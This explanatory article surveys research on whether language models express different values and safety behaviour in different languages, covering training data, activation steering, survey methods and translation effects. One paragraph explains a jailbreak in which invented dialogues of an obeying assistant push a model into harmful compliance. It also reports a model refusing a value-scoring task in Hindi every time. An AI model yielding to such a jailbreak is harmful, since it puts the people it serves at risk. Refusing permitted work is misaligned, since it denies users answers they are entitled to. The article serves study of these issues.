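# Do language models have different values and safety behavior in different languages?

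## What could explain a model behaving differently in different languages?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a single model usually works in dozens of languages. Developers train a model to have a stable assistant character, meaning a set of values, manners and limits, so that it gives honest advice, stays polite and refuses to help someone poison another person. Researchers have to check whether that character stays the same when the language changes.

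In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) asked DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model how a user who wants to join a protest against new labor laws should respond to a worried sister who says it is dangerous. Piper asked the question three times in each of several languages, using translations by paid human translators. In English, the model coached the user on reassuring the sister ("Be calm, loving, and confident"). In Chinese, it offered similar coaching but also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, and suggested petitions or a message to a representative instead.

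DeepSeek was more reluctant to give advice on protesting when asked in Chinese. The language alone does not explain this, because ChatGPT readily gave such advice in Chinese too. The reluctance could come from the Chinese text DeepSeek's model was trained on, from something its developers did afterwards, or even from a nuance of the translated question. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a model learns its languages.

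### How a model comes to speak many languages

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, news story, forum thread or piece of code, and predicts how it continues. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. The model learns Hindi by predicting Hindi text, so along with the grammar it learns what Hindi writers tend to say about marriage, God or the government.

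English dominates the text used to train language models. One of the main sources is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages and says its data has always leaned toward English. This imbalance matters because, as *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains, answers tend to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question. Part of the reason may be that models cut text into short fragments called tokens. Chinese and English use different tokens, so what a model learned from Chinese pages bears most directly on what it writes in Chinese.

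Pretraining produces a model that can continue any document but only roughly plays the part of an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters so that helpful, accurate and harmless replies become more likely. These dialogues are also uneven across languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, distinguishes the amount of training data from its composition. Training for consistent values may work better where data is plentiful. A language's data might also include a large share of professional writing, for instance, and that kind of text may carry values of its own.

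Financial incentives also play a part. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking and correcting a model's political answers costs money in every language, but the returns vary by language market. A provider that weighs cost against return will do most of this work where scrutiny is strongest. Developers would therefore have reason to do more of it in some languages than others even if the web held equal amounts of text in every language.

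Outsiders seldom know how much text in each language a commercial model was trained on, so they estimate it from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl. A high-resource language has more than 1% of the pages, a medium-resource language 0.1 to 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) studied 30 languages besides English and classified 11 as high-resource, 10 as medium and 9 as low.

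The measure is crude because it counts pages rather than speakers, so a widely spoken language can still rank low. It also doesn't account for post-training. And it can be misleading for models from Chinese companies, which have probably learned from a larger share of Chinese text than Common Crawl contains, as Yoo and colleagues note of Alibaba's Qwen3.

### What researchers can see inside a model

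Researchers can infer a model's values from its answers or examine the numbers it computes while producing them. They cannot look the values up, because training does not leave a list of them in the model.

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, and such a list is an activation. Three numbers fix a point in a room. Several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, though lengths and angles work there just as they do in the room. Researchers look in this space for directions, lines along which one property increases. To find a direction for harmfulness, they give the model many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average the activations of each group at a chosen layer, and subtract:

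$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the activation for a new request lies far along $d$, the request resembles the harmful group. This is only a correlation, so researchers test for causation by adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behavior changes. This technique is called steering. The same subtraction gives the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default assistant state from states in which it plays another role.

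Suppose researchers extract a harmfulness direction once from English requests and once from Swahili ones. To compare the two they use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have 0. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 although the second is twice as long. Length is worth measuring separately because a short direction indicates that the two groups of texts lie close together, so the model separates them only faintly. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always score close to 0, so even 0.5 is a sign of much in common. Two measurements in the same language score slightly below 1 because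 each uses a limited sample of texts, so a fair comparison between languages uses that score as the maximum instead of 1.

### One character or several

The simplest explanation for cases like the protest question is uneven training. On this explanation, a model has one character but expresses it less reliably in languages where it had less training or a different kind of training. Similarly, a doctor who moves abroad keeps her ethics, but in a language she half knows, she may not notice that a question about pills is a question about an overdose. This explanation allows a model's answers to differ between languages, so it is looser than the "polyglot hypothesis" in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026), which holds that a model answers the same way in every language. The paper's rival "multitude" hypothesis holds that the answer depends on the language, as if one model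 contained many monolingual ones.

The several-characters reading is the stronger claim that the language of the conversation selects among different characters, each with its own values. DeepSeek's Chinese adviser would then be a different character from the English one, rather than a garbled version of it.

During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from films. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model has already learned, which they call the Assistant,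 and makes it the default, rather than replacing them all with something new.

*The persona selection model* states its theory formally in terms of probability. After pretraining, a model holds a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example, a request paired with an approved reply, is evidence that raises the probability of Assistants that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, and the conversation itself can shift it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a known jailbreak in which a user fills the prompt with invented dialogues where the assistant obeys every harmful request. The model complies because the dialogues are strong evidence that this Assistant always does. They explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across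 all contexts.

If fake dialogues can shift the Assistant character, a change of language might too. Marks and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Switching between Hindi and English changes a text far more than using an old name for a bird. Yoo and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for differences between languages: if pretraining text portrays assistants and AI systems differently in each language, a model may learn a different Assistant for each. They add that nobody can test this without access to the training data.

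A model could treat the assistant as the same character in every language or as a separate character in each, and these possibilities can lead to different behavior. Suppose that after pretraining a model gives equal weight to a frank assistant and a flattering one, and that each post-training example is four times as likely to come from the frank one. By Bayes's rule, each example multiplies the odds of frankness by four, so three English examples raise them from even to 64 to 1. Suppose also that there are no examples in Hindi. If the model treats the assistant as the same character in both languages, the odds in Hindi are also 64 to 1, and any flattery there comes from the model playing the frank character poorly. If it treats the Hindi assistant as a separate character, the odds there remain even, and Hindi users get the flatterer half the time. The model could also fall between these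 cases, treating an English example as partial evidence about the Hindi assistant.

The persona selection model also allows for one character played poorly, so it does not by itself favor the explanation that a model plays different characters in different languages. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so, and the mistake comes from the author's knowledge rather than the scientist's personality. Likewise, a model with weak Swahili may be playing the usual Assistant character, but badly.

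### The null hypothesis

There may be no real difference to explain, though both readings assume there is one. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers even in one language. Piper asked chatbots which qualities children should learn at home. ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, and tolerance and respect first in English, which fits a familiar picture of the two cultures. But DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese. Piper advised against being too quick to use "culture" to explain what is often random variation. Psychologists and linguists have disagreed over the same issue. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, interpreted the differences between GPT's Chinese and English answers as cultural tendencies, and Sun and Wang (2025) wrote a critical reply, *The fragility of "cultural tendencies"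 in LLMs*.

Repeating a prompt can rule out chance as the cause of a difference between languages, but it can't rule out a translation problem. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small test of 2026 models, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score topics such as democracy and abortion by how important and positive they are for society. It gave scores in the other languages but refused all 20 times in Hindi. Chance doesn't explain a result that consistent, but a loaded word in the Hindi prompt could, because it would be present in all 20 attempts. The difference may also come from outside the model. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, warn that chatbot providers may apply hidden instructions or filters that vary with the user's language.

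### What each explanation predicts

| | Uneven training | Several characters | Noise or translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap grow as training data shrinks? | Yes, from high- to low-resource languages | Not necessarily; it can be wide in a high-resource language | Not from noise; perhaps from worse translations |
| Are the deviations errors, or a coherent alternative set of values? | Errors, scattered across topics | Coherent values that hold across topics and wordings | Neither; they fade with repetition and better wording |
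| Does a little training close the gap? | Yes, often even training in another language | Only if it reaches that language's own character | There is no real gap to close |
| Is the inner representation the same but weaker, or different in kind? | Same direction, fainter | A different direction | The same, within measurement error |

None of these tests is conclusive. A gap that widens as training data shrinks suggests uneven training, but translation software also tends to be worst in low-resource languages, so badly translated prompts could produce the same pattern. A wide gap in a high-resource language is evidence against uneven training only if the training in that language was similar in kind. If uneven training also covers differences in the composition of the data, as Anthropic's researchers propose, it can explain almost any pattern of gaps, and researchers have to judge it by the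 nature of the deviations instead.

If a model takes on a different character in another language, its behavior should differ consistently across tasks. In Anthropic's example, two people submit the same business plan for feedback, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. If the Hindi answer is more encouraging only because of a slip, the model's other Hindi answers need not be more encouraging too. If a more encouraging character wrote it, the model should also be warmer in Hindi about an essay or a quarrel with a friend, however the request is worded. Even if the differences are consistent, the model's values may be the same in both languages. Wang and Suresh study questions that don't specify a country, such as one about unemployment insurance. A model that explains American rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese is behaving consistently,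 and may be guessing where the user lives.

Matching answers can also mislead. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a chat window, reasoned in English and then translated its reply. This would make its answers agree across languages even if it would have answered differently when reasoning in Hindi. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) notes that opinions that agree across languages may be shared, or they may be separate and agree by chance or because of later processing. The paper tests this by training a model toward a political position on English data only, then questioning it in the other languages. If its opinions shift in those languages too, they are connected. Such a shift is strong evidence against the model having a fully separate character in each language, though training in English might also shift several loosely connected characters at once.

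The last row of the table depends on the geometry. A faint version of the same character should show up as a high cosine similarity and a short direction, and a different character as a low cosine similarity, whatever the direction's length. A measured value could fall between these, such as a similarity of 0.6 between English and Swahili. Researchers would then have to steer the model in Swahili, once with the English direction and once with the Swahili one, to see whether the difference between the directions affects its behavior.

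## How can a real difference between languages be told from noise?

Much of the evidence on the values of language models comes from value surveys, which researchers designed to measure people's moral, social and political attitudes. The latest wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) is available in more than 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), so a researcher can ask a model the same question in Spanish and in Korean and compare the answers. But a model's answer also depends on details that a person would barely notice, such as which option comes last, and a researcher can mistake their influence for an effect of language.

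### Getting an answer from a model

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to four small open models in English, German and Czech. One prompt asks how important family is in human life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all), and tells the model to "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else." Libovický replaced phrases like "your life" with "human life" because models tend to reject questions about their own experience.

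A prompt like this is a forced choice. A researcher can let the model write its answer, usually many times because the output is partly random. Alternatively, the researcher can use the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token before it writes anything, comparing those of "A", "B" and "C" and counting the most likely as the answer. This second method takes one run per prompt and removes chance from the result.

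The most likely first token isn't always the answer the model would have written. A model might give "A" the highest probability among the answer labels, but begin with "I think" and choose C if allowed to write a full answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that such mismatches are frequent, and more so in models that are worse at following instructions. It also reports that models favor certain labels regardless of the content of the options. If a model follows instructions less well in Swahili than in English, some of the apparent difference in its values between the two languages may come from the method used to read its answers.

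A model that can write freely may not choose an answer at all. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that models rarely gave a valid answer unless the prompt told them to pick one. *GYROval* (2026) mentions spot checks of GPT-4 in which five of six free answers favored neither side. Forcing a choice turns such an answer into an opinion. Researchers disagree about the overall effect of forcing a choice. *GYROval* cites one finding that forced choices become closer to random after correction for answer order and labels, and another that models resemble particular cultures more strongly when they can answer freely.

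### What moves an answer besides language

Rupprecht and colleagues tested how easily models' survey answers change. They altered 62 World Values Survey questions in ten ways, such as reversing the options, adding typing errors or rephrasing the question. They asked nine models from 2024 every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models chose an option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. The increase ranged from 5% in the least affected model to about twentyfold in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models' answers changed less, but rephrasing a question still affected them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

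A preference for the last option mainly distorts a comparison between languages when it is stronger in one than in another. Suppose a model chooses "agree" 70% of the time in both English and Swahili when it answers based on content, but in Swahili it picks the last option regardless of content half the time. If "disagree" comes last, the model agrees in 70% of English runs and 35% of Swahili ones, and a researcher might report a large difference in values. Reversing the options in half of the prompts raises the Swahili figure to 60%. A 10-point gap remains because the answers chosen by position are now split evenly between "agree" and "disagree", which pulls the Swahili figure toward 50%. Software such as the toolkit in *QSTN* (2025) can shuffle the options automatically, but shuffling can't make the model answer based on content equally often in both languages.

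Libovický varied two other choices that papers often leave unstated. The model either gave its number at once or wrote a justification first (chain of thought), and it either always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding) or drew one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), as chatbots normally do. To measure the effect, Libovický calculated how far the models' answers were from those of American respondents. The distance is the mean squared difference between the model's answer and the American average across the questions, with each answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069.

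| Distance from American answers | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampling | Justification first, greedy | Justification first, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

When the four models justify their answers, Mistral is the closest to Americans under sampling and the second farthest under greedy decoding. Its distance from Americans grows from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the distance between Germans and Iranians, although the model is the same. This casts doubt on the assumption that a model's resemblance to a culture is a property of the model and not an artifact of the test, which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call "stability" in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

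Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference between languages. If a model is 55% likely to agree in French and 45% likely in Czech, under greedy decoding it will always agree in French and disagree in Czech. Sampling would reveal the near tie, but only with enough repetitions. If a model agrees half the time in both languages, the two measured shares will typically differ by about 35 percentage points with four samples per language, and by about 7 points with 100. Libovický found that about 100 simulated interviews were needed for a stable average distance, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

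Repeating a questionnaire doesn't remove the influence of earlier answers on later ones. Libovický also examined how answers to different questions correlate. For example, people who want a larger role for religion also tend to want mothers of small children at home. When answers were sampled with justifications, Mistral matched American averages best, but its answers were much more tightly correlated with one another than Americans' answers are. Coherence across topics would be one sign of a separate character in a language. But Libovický asked all the questions in one conversation, so the model's earlier answers were in its context when it gave later ones, which may explain some of the coherence. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids this problem.

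### Translation

A survey's official translations aren't always available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on Asian opinion surveys that had been conducted in local languages, but the public files contained the questions only in English. Its annotators had to translate the questions again. Several of them worked on overlapping subsets to check their agreement, and the researchers machine-translated some of the results back into English to look for changes in meaning.

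Machine translation is cheaper than human translation, but *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a comparison of the morals that people and models draw from stories, points out that it could flatten cultural differences or add variation through mistakes. Tests of ability provide good evidence of flattening. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On Belebele, a reading test, they scored 98.8% in English, 94.1% with human translations and 97.7% with the model's translations. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%. The paper suggests that a language model's translations stay close to the English original, which makes them easier for other models. Value questions have no right answers, but a model might similarly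 give its English answer to a Hindi question that closely follows English phrasing.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* directly tests how translation affects answers to opinion questions. Five models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a test that places people on a left–right economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian social one. The researchers first used the official Spanish and French versions, then new translations made with DeepL. Of the 13 differences between languages that didn't depend on a handful of statements, 12 remained with the new translations. The researchers also reworded the English, Spanish and French versions by using DeepL to translate them into German and back.

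In French, the economic score of GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, was 1.7 points further left than in English with the official version of the questionnaire, 1.6 points with DeepL's version and 3.1 points with the reworded versions. The direction stayed the same, but rewording nearly doubled the gap. In Spanish, the direction changed too. The score was 0.1 points further left than in English with the official version, 0.3 points further right with DeepL's version and 1.0 point further left after rewording. A researcher with only one version could have reported any of these Spanish results as the effect of the language.

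Translation seems less likely to explain some of the larger effects. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares moral judgments in Chinese and English, measuring effects as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. It reports a translation bias below 0.025 and observed differences above 1.6. The effects were also larger in the set of moral cases with the closer translations, the opposite of what one would expect if poor translation had caused them.

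### Measuring the effect of language in bits

To compare the influence of language with that of answer order or labels, researchers need a common scale. Labat and colleagues use one from information theory. It starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer $R$ is:

$$H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

Here $p(r)$ is the share of prompts that get answer $r$. An answer that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once the language $L$ of the question is known:

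$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L), \qquad H(R \mid L) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,H(R \mid L=\ell)$$

The second term is the entropy that remains within each language, averaged over the languages. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 90% of French prompts and 10% of Czech ones, and disagrees in the rest. With equal numbers of prompts, the pooled answers split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. Within either language the entropy is

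$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

so knowing the language removes 0.53 bits. Now suppose the model agrees half the time in each language. The pooled answers look exactly the same as before, but knowing the language removes nothing and the mutual information is 0.

Positive mutual information shows that answers depend on the language, but one has to look at the answers themselves to see how. If the model agreed in 90% of French prompts and 50% of Czech ones, the mutual information would be 0.15 bits. The Czech answers would then express a less reliable version of the French opinion, not a contrary one. The uneven-training reading predicts this pattern, whereas a split of 90% and 10% would fit the several-characters reading better.

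### Polyglots or multitudes?

Labat and colleagues avoided machine translation by using the European Values Study, a survey whose questions human translators had prepared for interviews across Europe. The multilingual archive of its questionnaires matched some questions with the wrong text in another language or with no text, so the researchers realigned 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They tested models on the 24 questions with five-point scales, most of which run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

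The researchers then generated 5,760 versions of each question by combining eight languages, the 120 possible orders of the five answers, two types of answer label, and three ways of ending the prompt (with nothing, a space or a new line after the final colon). They counted the label with the highest probability as the answer, so each version produced exactly one. Every language had the same 720 combinations of order, label and ending, so a preference for the last option that was equally strong in all languages could not create a difference between them.

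Labat and colleagues ruled out most models before comparing languages because their answers were too inconsistent. They first put ten of their 24 questions to over thirty open models and measured how often each model gave its most common answer to a question. Random guessing would score 20%, and only seven models exceeded 40%. All seven had been through post-training: two versions of Llama 3.1, four of Qwen2.5, and Mistral Nemo. The most consistent was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which averaged 59% over all 24 questions. The same model without post-training chose answers largely by their position. On the ten questions, answer order accounted for 0.93 bits of its uncertainty and language for 0.015. The effect of order could hide any difference between languages, so this result does not show that pretraining gives a model the same values in every language.

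In the seven consistent models, language carried between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of information about the answer, averaged over the 24 questions. Answer order carried between 0.21 and 0.26 bits. In four of the seven models, it carried more than language did. The type of label and the end of the prompt each carried about 0.03 bits or less.

Order has a built-in advantage in this comparison. With 5,760 answers to a question, there are 720 for each language but only 48 for each order, and small groups look more uniform by chance. Labat and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalized value for each feature $X$ of the prompt:

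$$\mathrm{NMI}(R,X) = \frac{2\,I(R;X)}{H(R)+H(X)}$$

After normalization, language scored higher than option order in all seven models, at 0.08 to 0.15 against 0.05 to 0.06. Part of this gap comes from the formula. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of 3 bits and 120 equally common orders have 6.9, so the score for order is divided by a much larger number. It is safer to conclude that language influenced answers about as much as option order did, and far more than labels or spacing.

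The averages also hide large differences between questions. For each of six statements, the table gives the mean mutual information across the seven models. For the two largest models, it also gives the number of languages in which the most common answer was agreement, neutrality or disagreement.

| Subject of the statement | Mutual information with language | Llama-3.1-70B: agree / neutral / disagree | Qwen2.5-72B: agree / neutral / disagree |
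|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 bits | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Children have a duty to care for ailing parents | 0.43 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Work comes before spare time | 0.39 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Same-sex couples make good parents | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Employers should prefer men to women | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |

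All seven models rejected discrimination against women in all eight languages. Their answers on work and family duty depended much more on the language. When asked about putting work before spare time, Llama most often agreed in two languages and most often disagreed in three, so the language changed which side it took. On the duty to care for parents, Llama most often agreed in every language, but the language still carried 0.27 bits of information about its answer because it agreed more reliably in some languages than in others.

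Labat and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like a polyglot on one question, giving the same answer in every language, and like a multitude on another, giving different answers. They also noticed that when a model answers a question consistently across languages, different models tend to agree on it too. They suggest that preference fine-tuning, a form of post-training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, may shape answers to some questions more than others. Developers have strong reasons to train every model to reject sex discrimination and few reasons to train any particular view of leisure. Russian and Norwegian writers also probably disagree more about same-sex parents than about leisure, so pretraining text alone would not easily explain why Llama and Qwen gave the same answer on same-sex parents in both languages. The study didn't test this explanation, which could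 be done by following a model's answers through successive stages of post-training.

If the explanation is right, post-training can affect all eight languages at once, which is hard to reconcile with the model having a fully separate character in each. Answers would still differ by language on subjects that post-training did not cover. Those differences could be gaps in the training of one character or remnants of several, so they don't show which view is correct.

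Labat and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on only 24 questions. All eight languages are European, so we can't tell from the results whether the differences grow in low-resource languages. The answers were taken from the probabilities the models gave to the option labels, and the models might have answered differently if asked to write out an answer. The study varied the order and labels of the options but used only one translation per language, so the calculation would count a loaded word in the Czech version as an effect of language.

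Libovický raises a further problem with every value survey of a model. Surveys of people rely on a link between answers and conduct. For example, a man who says that men should do their share of the housework may vote for a party that agrees. But a model might endorse the same statement and still write advice or stories that assume the opposite.

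## Do a model's survey answers follow the opinions of people who speak the language?

When a model answers survey questions differently in Arabic and English, its Arabic answers may be the ones most Arabic speakers would give, or they may differ in some other way. To find out, researchers have to measure how much the model's answers change with the language, and whether the change brings them closer to the answers of people who speak it.

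In 2023, Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model, with those of people in many countries. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Most researchers who have since repeated the comparison with newer models and more languages have found much the same result.

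### Distance and direction

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. They paired the languages with thirteen countries, such as Hindi with India and Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Their measure of direction is

$$\text{alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

where $B$ is the model's answer to the plain English question, $R$ its answer to the changed prompt, and $H$ the spread of answers among the matching respondents. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. Alignment is positive if the new prompt brought the model closer to those people.

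For example, a question on the importance of religion might have four options, placed at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose 80% of respondents answer "very important" (0) and 20% "rather important" (1/3), while the model's English answer is "not very important" (2/3), which is on average 0.60 away from theirs. If the model's answer in their language is one step closer, at "rather important", the distance falls to 0.27 and the alignment is 0.33. If it is one step further away, at "not at all important", the distance grows to 0.93 and the alignment is −0.33.

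Wedgwood and colleagues switched the language of the prompts and also tested three ways of adding a country to prompts in the local language. The table shows how far answers moved on average when only the language changed, then the alignment for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Movement, language only | Alignment, language only | "I am from [country]" | "Answer as if you are from [country]" | "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" |
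|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching the language changed all four models' answers, but only Gemini's moved closer to those of the language's speakers, and only slightly. The other three models' answers moved slightly further away. Asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer produced the best match for every model except Claude, for which asking it to answer as such a person did equally well.

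The gains from naming a country were uneven. Naming one brought GPT-5.4's predictions of other people's answers 0.187 closer to those answers on religion and science, its best category. All four models did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States, where the English answers needed only small and selective corrections. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models represent each culture only roughly, which helps with large contrasts such as religious belief but much less with trust in institutions.

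The study has only one answer per question and prompt, so some of the movement may be due to chance. A single answer also can't match a divided population. If half of a country chooses each end of the scale, any answer is an average of 0.5 away from people's responses. The remaining distances, around 0.3, therefore overstate how much the models disagree with people. This affects the alignment scores less because the same population appears on both sides of the subtraction.

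### Switching language or naming a nationality

In that study, the prompts that named a country were also in that country's language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested the effects of language and named nationality separately and together. It asked ten models, most of them from 2024, 63 questions in eleven languages and ran each prompt 12 times. Of the questions, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which summarizes attitudes to work and life in six dimensions, such as individualism. One set of prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Another was in English and asked for the perspective of a person of a given nationality, such as a Brazilian. A third used the local language and named the nationality.

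Language changed the answers about as much as nationality did. The paper measures variation by dividing the standard deviation of the answers across countries by their mean. On the World Values Survey questions, this was 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when the nationality changed but the language stayed English, compared with 0.21 for real respondents.

When only the prompt's language changed, the models' answers weakly followed the differences between people in different countries. For each question, the paper correlates the models' answers with people's across the eleven countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' answers rise and fall from country to country exactly as people's do, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. With the language alone, the average correlation was 0.23 on the World Values Survey and 0.10 on the Hofstede dimensions. Naming the nationality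 in English raised the averages to 0.44 and 0.53. Naming it in the local language, such as asking in Japanese about a Japanese person, gave lower averages than English did, at 0.38 and 0.28.

The paper also correlates answers across questions, to see whose overall profile the models resemble. Selecting some of the countries makes it possible to follow each population through the three kinds of prompt:

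| Similarity to respondents in | English, no nationality | Local language, no nationality | English, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Asking in Arabic, Hindi, Persian or Chinese brought the models' answers somewhat closer to the opinions of the matching populations, though the match was very low to begin with. For India, using the language helped slightly more than specifying the nationality, but the models' Hindi answers still had a correlation of only 0.25 with Indian opinion, compared with 0.70 with American opinion. Asking in Russian moved the answers a little further from Russian opinion, lowering the correlation from 0.30 to 0.23. The models' Hindi answers matched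 Russian opinion better, with a correlation of 0.41.

Some of the agreement between models and speakers may come from the wording of the translated questions. The English question is whether "casual sex" is justifiable. The German version, according to the paper's back-translation, is about something narrower, intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Germans and models both answered the German version, so their answers could match each other and differ from the English ones even if they share no German view of sex. The correlation between models' and people's answers to this question was 0.62 when only the language changed, one of the highest for any question.

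When a prompt names a nationality, the model may produce a caricature. Asked for a Dutch person's idea of an ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. When answering as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". Stereotyping can improve a survey score, because a stereotype is often right about, for example, which of two countries is more religious.

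### A result that points the other way

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, from September 2025, reports that prompting a model in the language of a country's questionnaire improved its alignment with that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 cases. The cases combine eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt. Two of the three kinds told the model to pretend to be from the country, and one of those also gave it examples of real survey results from there. Only a third of the cases therefore tested the effect of language without naming the country. The 82% also includes improvements of any size.

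The paper scores alignment from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the spread of people's answers. For China, the eight models averaged 0.812 in English, 0.837 in Chinese, and 0.836 in English with the country named. For Germany, the corresponding scores were 0.841, 0.861, and 0.861. By this measure, switching the language raised alignment about as much as naming the country.

GPT-5, the newest model tested, followed a different pattern and gained more from naming the country than from a change of language. Prompting it in Chinese raised its score for China from 0.835 to 0.860, but naming the country in an English prompt raised it to 0.895. Prompting it in German slightly lowered its score for Germany, while naming the country raised it from 0.883 to 0.913. When the prompt already named the country, switching to Chinese or German added less than 0.003. The average result may therefore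 come largely from older models that responded poorly to an instruction to answer as a Chinese or German person.

The paper's method of questioning probably matters too. Its models stated a percentage for each option, for example 31% for the first and 4% for the second, instead of picking one. Percentages suit a population better than a single speaker, so the language of the prompt would hint at which population to describe, with a Chinese prompt suggesting the Chinese population.

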